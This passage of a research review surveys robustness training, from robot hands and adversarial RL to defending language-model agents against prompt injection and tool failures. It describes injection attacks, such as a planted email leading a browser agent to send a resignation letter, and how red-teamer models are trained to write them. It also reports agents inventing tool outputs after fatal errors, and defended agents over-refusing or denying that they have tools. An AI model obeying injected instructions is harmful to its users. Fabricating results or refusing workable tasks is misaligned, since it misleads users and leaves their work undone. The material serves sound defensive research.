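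- When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but performance never quite caught up with that of a hand whose joint had been broken from the start.

Erasing the memory gives the most direct evidence for their account, because nothing else about the trial changed. The redrawn properties came from the training ranges, so only the sudden change was new. The broken joint is closer to an unseen disturbance, and recovery from it was only partial. The timing results exclude every trial that ended before 50 flips. This keeps the set of conditions constant, but the times describe only trials in which the controller coped.

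The controller's memory seems to contain physical information. Akkaya and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the controller's internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was near chance at the start of a trial and rose above 80% within seconds. For the Rubik's cube controller, accuracy on the cube's mass stayed at 50% to 60%, possibly because mass matters less for careful turns. In the block task, accuracy on size was 68% for the controller with small training ranges and 83% for one with much larger ranges, so broader training went with better use of memory.

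### Training against an adversary that applies forces

Domain randomisation draws disturbances at random. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to choose them. It pushes on set points of a simulated body, such as its feet, and earns reward when the controller loses it. If μ is the controller, ν the adversary and r the controller's reward at each step t, the objective is

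$$\max_{\mu}\; \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t,\, a_t^{\mu},\, a_t^{\nu})\right]$$

where s is the state of the body and the two a's are the actions of the controller and the adversary. Training alternates between the two networks, with one fixed while the other learns. This is close to the min-max objective for classifiers, except that the adversary learns a strategy for a whole episode instead of computing a new perturbation for each input.

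Pinto and colleagues trained controllers for simple simulated figures that run, hop or balance a pole, some with adversarial training and some without. Mass and friction stayed the same throughout training. When the team then changed both, the adversarially trained controllers earned more reward than the ordinary ones at most combinations.

The researchers had expected this transfer because errors in a simulation act much like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, is roughly a force against the direction of motion. Training against pushes therefore partly covers changes in friction, just as training with a large L2 limit covers some L-infinity changes. They did not train a controller directly on varied mass or friction, so the transfer share cannot be calculated.

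Unlike most adversarial training of classifiers, the method did not noticeably hurt performance under normal conditions. The best adversarially trained controller scored 7% to 8% higher than the best ordinary one on two tasks and about the same on the other three.

However, tests that change mass and friction can be too easy. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) uses much larger changes than earlier work because ordinary controllers could already handle the smaller ones. Adversarial training can also become unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the controller and produce overly aggressive disturbances. Pinto and colleagues had already warned that an adversary with too much force can make the task impossible.

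### What separates Go from the robot hand

The biggest difference between the cases is probably that KataGo's opponents trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days to find its weaknesses, while the researchers who poked the robot hand chose a few disturbances in advance. Nobody searched for the push most likely to make the hand drop the cube. KataGo also looks robust when nobody searches for its weaknesses. Many players had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the ring weakness before them.

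Control tasks show the same contrast. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used two adversarial training methods to train controllers that kept a simulated pendulum upright. The researchers then froze the controllers and trained a new adversary against each one for 200 episodes, and both controllers failed. A trained adversary might also find serious weaknesses in the robot hand.

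The hand also trained more broadly, across wide ranges of many physical properties, while KataGo's extra training consisted mainly of variations on one kind of position. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because always playing a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. Broader training might help KataGo, but the hand faced disturbances that nobody had optimised to defeat it, which is an easier test.

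KataGo and the robot hand can both adjust while acting. KataGo can search further ahead, which lowers every opponent's win rate, but the search relies on the same network that misjudges the rings. The hand adjusts using its memory, which records how the cube actually behaves. The hand can also often recover from a mistake, for example by turning a wrongly rotated face back, whereas losing a large ring usually decides a game of Go.

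An agent dealing with ordinary tool failures is closer to the robot hand, because nobody chooses timeouts to exploit the agent's weaknesses, and it can often try again. An agent reading a web page written by an attacker is closer to KataGo, especially if a wrong action, such as sending a payment, can't be undone.

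## Language-model agents trained to resist prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert the agent from its user's task. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. A planted email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

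Of the ways to train agents for robustness, training against prompt injection most resembles adversarial training, because the attacker looks for whatever works best, much as PGD does. The perturbation family is any text an attacker can place in content the agent reads. This family is so broad that an "unseen" attack is usually a new way of searching it, like the two-step attack on one-step classifiers or the new ring attacks on KataGo.

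### Training on collected attacks

PGD needs gradients, which can't pass through an agent's tool calls, so developers often train a second language model, the red-teamer, to write the attacks. The red-teamer receives a reward of 1 when the agent carries out the planted instruction and 0 otherwise. The developers then train the agent on all the injections that worked.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, compared two ways of doing that training. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to respond to a task containing an injection with the same actions it took on the clean version. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the contaminated task itself and earns the reward

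$$r = u\,(1 - h)$$

where u is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and h is 1 if it carries out the injected one. An agent that stops as soon as it sees something suspicious earns nothing, because the user's task is unfinished.

Both methods differ from that of Mądry and colleagues in the timing of their attacks. PGD training attacks the current network at every step, while this red-teamer attacks a frozen copy of the original agent. The collection therefore can't include weaknesses that appear only after training.

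### More attacks, no better defence

Two published red-teaming methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith looked much stronger, hijacking the agent at least once on 68.75% of the tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and collecting 7,132 working attacks to RL-Hammer's 4,282.

He and colleagues trained one copy of the model on each collection and did the same with a second model, Llama-8B. They tested the agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, using three attacks that were absent from training. One was a fixed set of injections. The other two, TAP and GENETIC, rewrite their text up to about 250 times per task in response to what the agent does. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. Its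 last column is for a third red-teamer, which He and colleagues built themselves.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but the gap is wide in only one. The two Llama-8B comparisons are also weak evidence about the effect of quantity, because the collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). On Qwen3-4B, where PISmith had two thirds more attacks, its agent did worse by eight tasks with reinforcement learning and better by one task with supervised fine-tuning. The 2,850 extra attacks seem to have brought no reliable benefit,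 though there is little evidence that they did harm.

The 40 tasks are also unusually hard because He and colleagues chose only tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B. The counts therefore describe known weak spots rather than the average task.

### Many wordings of one technique

He and colleagues think the extra attacks were mostly rewordings. A red-teamer earns the same reward for repeating a technique as for finding a new one, so the reward does little to encourage further search once something works. Both tools include a term that encourages variety, but it measures differences in text. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their model satisfied its variety measure by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant words. An agent trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one technique but remain vulnerable to others.

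To test this, the team had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details of the task. They turned each description into a vector and looked for a small set of components from which they could rebuild all the descriptions:

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_1$$

The columns of X are the description vectors, the 32 columns of D are the shared components, and Γ holds the amount of each component in each description. The second term pushes most of those amounts to zero, so each description uses only a few components. Another language model then graded, from 0 to 1, how completely the components explained an attack outside the collection.

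If a red-teamer keeps finding new techniques, its components should explain outside attacks increasingly well. For attacks collected on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving or fell after about the first fifth of training. This resembles Mintun and colleagues' finding that training transformations help most when at least one is close to the test corruption.

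The remedy is to pay the red-teamer for novelty. Its extra reward is

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

where s is 1 if the attack works and E is the score above, measured against the techniques found so far. A working attack that the components explain almost completely, with E at 0.9, earns an extra 0.1. One that they barely explain, with E at 0.2, earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. He and colleagues rebuild the components every 25 training steps and keep the old descriptions, so the red-teamer can't profit by returning to a technique it has already used.

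With this reward, the score on outside attacks reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-8B, and the resulting collections gave the best defence in all four set-ups. They were also the largest collections, at 8,299 and 2,112 attacks. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result on Qwen3-4B, where PIPETTE's collection was only 16% larger than PISmith's but cut hijacked tasks from 19 to 8. Training on equal-sized samples from each collection would have been a cleaner test. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

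Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises companies buying agents to ask how many distinct techniques the testing covered, because a count of successful attacks mostly measures how much effort the testers put in.

### How far the full method transfers

He and colleagues also changed how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent writes out whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. A further reward applies to individual tokens, or word fragments. The developers know where the injection is during training, so they can compute how likely the agent would be to write each token if warned about the injection and if told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely with the warning get a higher reward.

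On 420 AgentDojo tasks with the fixed test attack, these additions mattered less for security than for usefulness:

| Qwen3-4B | Hijacked | User's task finished under attack | Clean tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and the token reward | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

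Even if direct training on this attack had stopped it completely, the full method's transfer share would be about 0.97. That is far above the 0.2 to 0.4 typical of L-infinity-trained classifiers, but those classifiers were tested on unfamiliar families of perturbations, while this test used a new, fixed attack from the same family as the training attacks.

Attacks that adapt to the agent are a harder test. The next table reports results on the 40 difficult tasks against GENETIC, the stronger of the two search attacks. Meta SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also train the model.

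| Model | Defence | Hijacked | User's task finished under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta SecAlign | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 10.0% | 82.5% |

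Fixed attacks would not have distinguished the two defences on Qwen3.6-27B. Five such attacks hijacked the SecOPD agent on an average of 0.52% of tasks and the PIPETTE agent on 0.48%.

PIPETTE's advantage may come partly from practising on tasks similar to those in the test. Its practice tasks come from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with some of the same tools and similar attacker goals, while the rival agents were ready-made models from other teams. The attacker was also weak compared with those in the Go experiments. It was a 4-billion-parameter model with about 250 attempts per task and no instructions tailored to the defence. He and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

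### The cost in ordinary tasks

Some of the low hijack rates came from agents that had become less capable. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced Llama-8B's completion rate on clean tasks from 40.2% to 15.5%. An agent that completes so few of its user's tasks may also be too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, argue that this kind of damage is general. They ran agents on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, each limited to ten steps. They included no real attacks, but in about 30% of the tool results they inserted harmless phrases that sound like attacks. StruQ and SecAlign are earlier defences that fine-tune a model on examples of injections.

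| Agent | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The first column is the most informative because at the first step the agent has seen only its instructions and the user's request, so a suspicious tool result can't explain the failure. StruQ agents mostly produced malformed tool calls, and SecAlign agents often denied having tools that their instructions had just listed. Li and Zhao say that retries then repeat the same failure until time runs out. That fits the results for Mistral-7B, but the StruQ version of Llama-3-8B got its first action wrong on 77% of tasks and still completed 80%,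 so it must usually have recovered.

Li and Zhao's completion figures need some caution because they probably count every run that stopped before the time limit, even if its answer was wrong. In every row, completed tasks and time-outs add up to 100%, which leaves no separate share for wrong answers. He and colleagues counted only correctly finished tasks and measured 40.2% for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B on the same 97 tasks. The two studies also report different effects for Meta SecAlign. Li and Zhao found that it barely reduced completion, although their baseline was the older Llama-3-8B, while He and colleagues saw clean-task success fall from 40.2% to 29.9%.

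Li and Zhao also claim that defence training fails to stop sophisticated attacks and can even make models easier to attack. They started with 1,000 prompts, half of them hostile, and picked 350 for close study. Of the 289 hostile prompts in that subset, the undefended Llama-3-8B refused 82.7%, the StruQ version 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. But they had chosen 160 of the 289 because an undefended model refused them and a defended one did not. This selection largely guarantees the result, and Li and Zhao describe the subset as a way to find kinds of failure, not to estimate overall performance. The 61 harmless prompts have a similar selection bias, so StruQ's 70.5% refusal rate on them does not measure how often it refuses ordinary text.

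Meta SecAlign's results on the full set of 1,000 prompts are more useful. This defence trains the model to treat text as untrusted when the surrounding software labels it as coming from outside. The model refused 79.6% of the hostile prompts when they were labelled this way, and 68.0% when they arrived as ordinary user requests, which the defence treats as trusted. Li and Zhao object that developers can't label hostile text without first detecting it. In an agent, though, the software can identify text that came from a tool and label all of it, hostile or not, as He and colleagues did in their tests.

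The failures were also very uneven. Meta SecAlign missed 53.4% of one category of hostile prompt and 2.8% of another. Li and Zhao take this as a sign that training taught the model to spot surface features of attacks. Such a shortcut would resemble learning the wording of one injected timeout, and it fits He and colleagues' explanation for PISmith's weak results.

Training agents to resist prompt injection doesn't seem to have to make them much worse at clean tasks. Agents with the full PIPETTE training finished slightly more clean tasks than their undefended versions on Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, and about one percentage point fewer on Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same attacks lowered the completion rate by about two points on Qwen3-4B and five on Llama-8B. StruQ and SecAlign teach the model to copy or prefer particular responses. PIPETTE also has the agent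 practise complete tasks and rewards it for finishing them, which probably explains much of the difference in clean-task performance.

### Repeated retraining by developers

Companies with agents in use run repeated rounds of adversarial training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers continuously attack successive versions of Gemini and use what they find to train the next one. For Gemini 2.5, they generated thousands of successful attacks in varied conversations, paired them with responses that ignored the injection and finished the user's task, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They also used reinforcement learning.

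This training excluded some tools, which allows an unusually direct test of transfer. The training data included attacks through email but not through calendar events. The table shows how often three attack algorithms, each optimised anew against the model being tested, made that model leak a passport number.

| Attack algorithm | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
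|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Averaged over the three algorithms, attack success fell by about 47 percentage points for both tools, but against TAP it fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for the calendar. The equal averages are weak evidence of complete transfer, because a real attacker would use the best algorithm available. As with the classifiers trained against several families, the weakest case is much worse than the average. Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in many ways besides this training, and Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability to follow instructions made it easier to attack in natural language. The effect of the training could therefore be larger or smaller than these differences.

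The model appeared much more robust against old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from training, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only these attacks. Adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or optimises against a particular defence, often get past published defences that resist fixed attacks well.

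Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of general ability, and they reject the view that it always makes models worse. Their main evidence is Gemini 2.5's high position on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbot answers. This ranking suggests that the model still converses well, but it provides little evidence about the multi-step tool use that Li and Zhao found so fragile.

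They also expect training alone to remain insufficient. In the calendar test, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information held TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had none of the new training. With the warning, the rate on Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. The warning has a drawback, since users sometimes want an agent to share private details with someone they trust.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a faster cycle of attack and retraining for its Atlas browser agent. A language model trained by reinforcement learning writes injections, tries them on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises them after reading the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. When it finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent, giving priority to the attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI had already released one agent updated this way to all Atlas users.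 The company also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

This cycle addresses a gap in PIPETTE's single pass because each round attacks the current version of the agent, as in KataGo's nine rounds of adversarial training. OpenAI aims to make attacks steadily harder and costlier, and says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It gave no attack success rates from before or after retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much harder each round makes the next attack. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts that a task doesn't need, and to check the agent's confirmation requests before it sends an email or makes a purchase.

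## OpenAgent: three kinds of training fault and four kinds of test

Most problems with an agent's tools come from ordinary changes and failures rather than attacks. A developer renames a function, a service goes down, or an update changes the input a tool needs. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied changes like these in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, using a test environment they call OpenAgent. They trained agents on three kinds of fault, separately and together, and tested them on four kinds of change. The results form a grid of training faults against test changes, much like Kang and colleagues' results for image classifiers.

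All the agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Their tasks concern places in Beijing, and the agents have twelve tools for looking up details such as coordinates, phone numbers, ticket prices and distances. Many tasks need a chain of calls. To find a place's phone number from its name, for example, an agent must first look up the coordinates and then give them to the phone tool. Lv and colleagues generated 6,050 training samples and 880 test samples, with one to six steps each. They replaced place names and phone numbers with random strings and used different places for training and testing, so an agent can't answer from memory.

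### Four tests

The tests fall into four tiers, which Lv and colleagues call perception, interaction, reasoning and internalisation. These are the tests they chose from each tier to judge their training method:

- Misleading description (tier 1): a familiar ticket-price tool keeps its name, but its description now says that it only calculates service fees. A new tool with a different name does the old job.
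- Redirection (tier 2): a tool returns an error saying that it is unavailable and naming another tool to use instead.
- Reversed order (tier 3): the lookups run backwards. A tool that turned phone numbers into names now turns names into phone numbers, so an agent that needs a place's coordinates must get its phone number first.
- Fatal error (tier 4): a tool that the task depends on stops working and nothing can replace it. The agent should say that it can't finish.

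### What clean training did to robustness

Lv and colleagues first trained agents without any deliberate faults. One agent learned by supervised fine-tuning on successful transcripts for 800 steps, and another by reinforcement learning for 280 steps, with most of its reward depending on getting the right answer. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed correctly. The figures for misleading descriptions and redirection are for the ticket-price tool.

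| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Misleading description | 20.6% | 40.8% | 64.3% |
| Redirection | 23.2% | 48.9% | 88.5% |
| Reversed order | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Question buried in chatter | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |

Both agents scored higher than the original model on every row. Lv and colleagues nevertheless conclude that robustness declines with training, because they measure each agent against its own accuracy on ordinary tasks. By that measure, the original model lost 30% of its accuracy when given a misleading description, and the supervised agent lost 50%.

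The decline was uneven. The supervised agent's loss on misleading descriptions peaked at 68% after 200 steps and then shrank. With reinforcement learning, the loss grew from 18% at step 40 to 30% at step 280, about the same as the original model's.

Some abilities did get worse in absolute terms. Accuracy on reversed order fell from 20.2% to 13.4% after 400 steps of supervised training. It was 15.1% at step 600, then jumped to 39.7% at step 800, and Lv and colleagues don't explain why. The original model refused to answer after 12.2% of fatal errors, but the supervised agent almost never did. Lv and colleagues also scored how readily an agent changes course after a failed call, with 1 meaning immediately. When the distance tool redirected the agent, this score fell from 0.99 before training to 0.12 after 800 supervised steps.

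Clean data doesn't always have this effect. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a larger Qwen model learned to operate computer applications from successful runs alone. Its score for recovering from the original model's mistakes rose slightly, from 19.9% to 23.6%. Training on an equal amount of text showing recoveries raised the score to 35.2%.

### Supervised and reinforcement-learned agents fail differently

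The two agents differed most when a tool result contained an instruction to do something else. In one example, the distance tool returned a message saying that it now required a setting of 3 instead of 2. The agent trained by reinforcement learning repeated the call with the new setting. The supervised agent made up a meaning for the new value and tried to look up a phone number.

Lv and colleagues suggest that the supervised agent learned to ignore results because every call in its training transcripts succeeded. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes its own mistakes, receives error codes and loses reward if it ignores them. Only the agent trained with reinforcement learning had some practice with errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm.

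Supervised agents also kept applying rules from training. When Lv and colleagues changed a ticket tool's discount factor to 0.1, one agent correctly wrote that it should divide 18.8 by 0.1, but answered 94 instead of 188. Dividing by 0.2, a factor used in training, gives 94.

However, the agent trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the supervised one when irrelevant chatter surrounded the question, and both lost about half their accuracy when the lookup order was reversed.

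*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) argued from card and navigation tasks that supervised fine-tuning copes poorly with changed rules. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) blame the training data instead. They trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the moves always named up, down, left and right. When the instructions renamed the moves 1 to 4, success fell to nearly zero because the models kept using the old words. When the researchers accepted the old words anyway, the models solved the puzzles about as well as before.

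The models had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed. Giving the moves random names in each training example largely solved the problem. Supervised training on examples with varied prompts and written reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the two tasks Lin and colleagues tested. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that studies favouring reinforcement learning trained their models under very different conditions.

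Neither OpenAgent agent refused often after a fatal error. When told the distance tool was unavailable, a supervised agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if the tool had calculated it. In one run, the agent trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged the failure but then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres, and in another it refused. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the reward. Every training task had an answer, so giving up never earned a reward.

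An independent experiment on the same base model suggests that the reward is only part of the cause. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave the model requests that needed a tool but provided no tools. Before training, the model made up a tool or a tool's output in 34.8% of cases. Reinforcement learning on tool use raised this to 41.4%, or to 90.2% if the model had to write out its reasoning before each call. The reasoning model also improved much more at its training task, so more effective training may explain part of the difference.

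One remedy, used in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), is to give a reward of 1 for refusing an unanswerable maths problem and 0 for refusing an answerable one.

### The three training perturbations

Lv and colleagues instead changed the supervised training data. Their method, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, mixes clean transcripts with altered ones:

$$D_{\text{train}} = (1-\alpha)\, D_{\text{clean}} \cup \alpha\, G(D_{\text{clean}})$$

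Here G alters a transcript and α is the share of altered transcripts, normally 0.3. Shares of 0.2 and 0.4 gave somewhat worse results on all four tests. G makes three kinds of change:

- Changed feedback: an unexpected result follows a tool call, such as a notice that the tool is obsolete. The transcript then shows a corrected call and continues normally.
- Unsolvable tasks: a tool returns a fatal error, no alternative exists, and the transcript ends with a refusal.
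- Renamed tools: a language model rewords the tools' names and descriptions, or adds small irrelevant changes to them.

*Hammer* (2024) used a similar renaming method earlier, replacing function and parameter names with random strings during training so that models would rely on the descriptions.

### What each perturbation improved

After 800 steps, the plain supervised agent had lost 50.4% of its ordinary accuracy on misleading descriptions, 45.3% on redirection and 28.0% on reversed order. It refused after 0.2% of fatal errors. The agent trained with all three perturbations lost 4.1%, 5.3% and 9.8% respectively, and refused after 99.6% of fatal errors.

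Lv and colleagues also trained separate agents, each on a single perturbation. The table shows how much each agent improved over plain fine-tuning. In the first three columns of results, a point is 1% of the agent's own accuracy on ordinary tasks, and in the last column, a point is one percentage point of the refusal rate.

| Perturbation in training | Misleading description | Redirection | Reversed order | Fatal error |
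|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed feedback only | +20.3 | +42.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Unsolvable tasks only | +11.5 | +8.8 | −3.7 | +99.0 |
| Renamed tools only | +35.5 | +11.1 | +17.4 | +1.9 |
| All three | +46.3 | +40.0 | +18.2 | +99.4 |

Each perturbation mainly improved one or two tests. If changed feedback counts as direct training for redirection, the transfer share on that test is about 0.26 for renaming and about 0.21 for unsolvable tasks. For fatal errors, renaming and changed feedback each have a share of about 0.02, so refusal hardly appeared unless the training included it.

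Renaming also helped with reversed order, which none of the training perturbations included. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments suggest that an agent can learn to ignore the list of tools in plain fine-tuning, because the list never changes. Renaming forces the agent to read the list, which also shows the new order of lookups. Lv and colleagues give a similar explanation. Changed feedback mainly teaches an agent to read tool results, which probably explains why it helped so much with redirection and hardly at all with reversed order.

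An agent that can read error messages will not necessarily refuse an unsolvable task, however. Changed feedback and unsolvable tasks can both begin with an error, but the agent always tries again in the first case and always stops in the second. An agent trained only on recoveries has never seen an example in which stopping was the right response.

Lv and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the smallest differences in the table, including the 3.7-point loss on reversed order, may be noise.

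### How unfamiliar the tests were

Lv and colleagues' claim that no pattern of variation from the test set appeared in training holds for the agents trained on clean data, but is too strong for those trained on perturbations. Their examples of changed feedback in training include redirection to another tool, and their unsolvable training tasks contain a fatal error with no alternative. Tiers 2 and 4 test these same kinds of perturbation, though in new places. The gains of 42.1 and 99.0 points therefore come from training directly on the kinds of perturbation tested, and are comparable to a classifier's gains on new pictures under the attack it trained on.

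The misleading-description test is partly familiar to an agent trained on renamed tools. The agent has practised recognising a tool under a new name, which it needs to do to find the right tool in this test. But in that training it never sees a familiar name with a description that rules out the name's old use.

Reversed order is the only test outside all three training families, and Lv and colleagues did not train an agent on it directly, so its transfer share is unknown. If direct training had removed the whole 28-point loss, renaming's share would be about 0.6. That would be high for an image classifier, but it comes from only one test. A stricter design would deliberately leave a whole family out of training.

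The size of the gain on reversed order is also uncertain. The plain agent's loss after 800 steps is 51.8% in the detailed results but 28.0% in the comparison with perturbation training. The redirection figures also differ, and Lv and colleagues don't explain the differences. The figures for misleading descriptions match.

### Problems with the relative scores

Measuring an agent's loss relative to its own ordinary accuracy can make it look more robust than it is. Suppose one agent completes 80% of ordinary tasks and 40% of perturbed ones, a relative loss of 50%. Another completes 50% and 40%, a relative loss of 20%. The second agent appears 30 points more robust, although both complete the same share of perturbed tasks.

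Lv and colleagues don't report the ordinary accuracy of the agents trained on perturbations, so it is unclear how much this affects the table. After 200 steps, the agent trained on all three perturbations scored 28.6% higher with misleading descriptions than on ordinary tasks. Misleading descriptions shouldn't make a task easier, so the agent's ordinary accuracy may have been unusually low, though Lv and colleagues take such results as evidence that the training prevents overfitting. At the same stage, the plain agent also did better on a perturbed test, completing 65.6% of ordinary tasks and 84.7% of the same tasks surrounded by chatter.

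The refusal rate needs a similar check. An agent that refused everything would score 100% on fatal errors, and Lv and colleagues don't report how often their agents refuse tasks they could finish. Training on refusals can make a model refuse too often. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a model fine-tuned to abstain from unanswerable questions also abstained from many answerable ones. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%, although it was about as accurate as before on the questions it attempted. The OpenAgent agent trained on all three perturbations probably doesn't refuse whenever it sees an error, because it kept most of its accuracy on redirection.

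All these results come from a synthetic environment with twelve tools, where Lv and colleagues control every error. To check whether the failures depend on this setup, they replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese mapping company, and retrained the agents on data from it. The supervised and reinforcement-learned agents showed the same trends. Lv and colleagues didn't repeat the perturbation training with the real service, so it is unknown whether training with renaming would still help with reversed order outside the synthetic environment.

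## AgentRobustBench: runtime errors left out of training

The OpenAgent tests mostly used kinds of change that some of the agents had trained on. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test by keeping one group of tool failures out of training. They trained a small model on typos, confusing lists of tools and misleading tool descriptions, then tested it on tools that return an error when called. The model recovered from these errors more often than a model trained on clean data. It also recovered more often than the original model, which had neither kind of training, but that lead was only about half as large.

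### Four groups of perturbations

The benchmark contains 199 tasks from five existing tool-use benchmarks. Each task has one correct tool call, such as a balance lookup with the user's account token. Zhou and colleagues applied 22 types of perturbation to these tasks, which gave 3,522 altered versions. They matched the types to bug reports from real agent software or to published studies, although four types have no bug report that fits exactly. (An earlier version of the study, *When Simulation Lies*, calls the benchmark RobustBench-TC.)

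The types fall into four groups, named after parts of a standard mathematical model of decision-making. In that model, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action, causes a transition to a new state and earns a reward. The last column of the table gives the typical loss of accuracy across 21 models.

| Group | Types | Example | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | The user's request contains typos | Under 5 points |
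| Action | 6 | A second tool has the right tool's name but the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward-relevant metadata | 6 | A tool's name suggests that it is cheap, but its description lists a higher cost | About 40 points |
| Transition | 6 | The first tool call returns a timeout | About 30 points |

"Reward-relevant metadata" means the text an agent uses to choose between tools and is unrelated to the reward in training. The transition group consists of runtime errors: timeouts, rate limits, invalid credentials, server errors, unreadable responses, and responses in the wrong format.

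To test how a model handles a runtime error, the software intercepts its first tool call and returns a fixed error message. It then scores the model's next turn, giving full credit for a correct call. In one example, a model trained on clean data tried to look up a bank balance and got a timeout. It asked the user for the account token again instead of repeating the call, and scored zero.

Larger models did not reliably cope better. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points to runtime errors, compared with 29.3 for Qwen3-8B.

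### Training on the other three groups

Zhou and colleagues call their training method ToolRL-DR, where DR stands for domain randomisation, the method used to train the Rubik's cube hand. It starts from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, and follows an existing reinforcement learning recipe called ToolRL. The model writes four answers to each prompt. Each answer gets up to 1 point for its format and up to 3 for the right tool name and parameters, and training makes answers that score above the average of the four more likely.

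Zhou and colleagues changed only the training data, replacing ToolRL's 4,000 clean samples with perturbed ones drawn evenly from the 16 types in the first three groups. One version of the model trained on 3,905 perturbed samples, and another on a roughly even mix of perturbed and clean samples. No training sample shares an ID with a test task.

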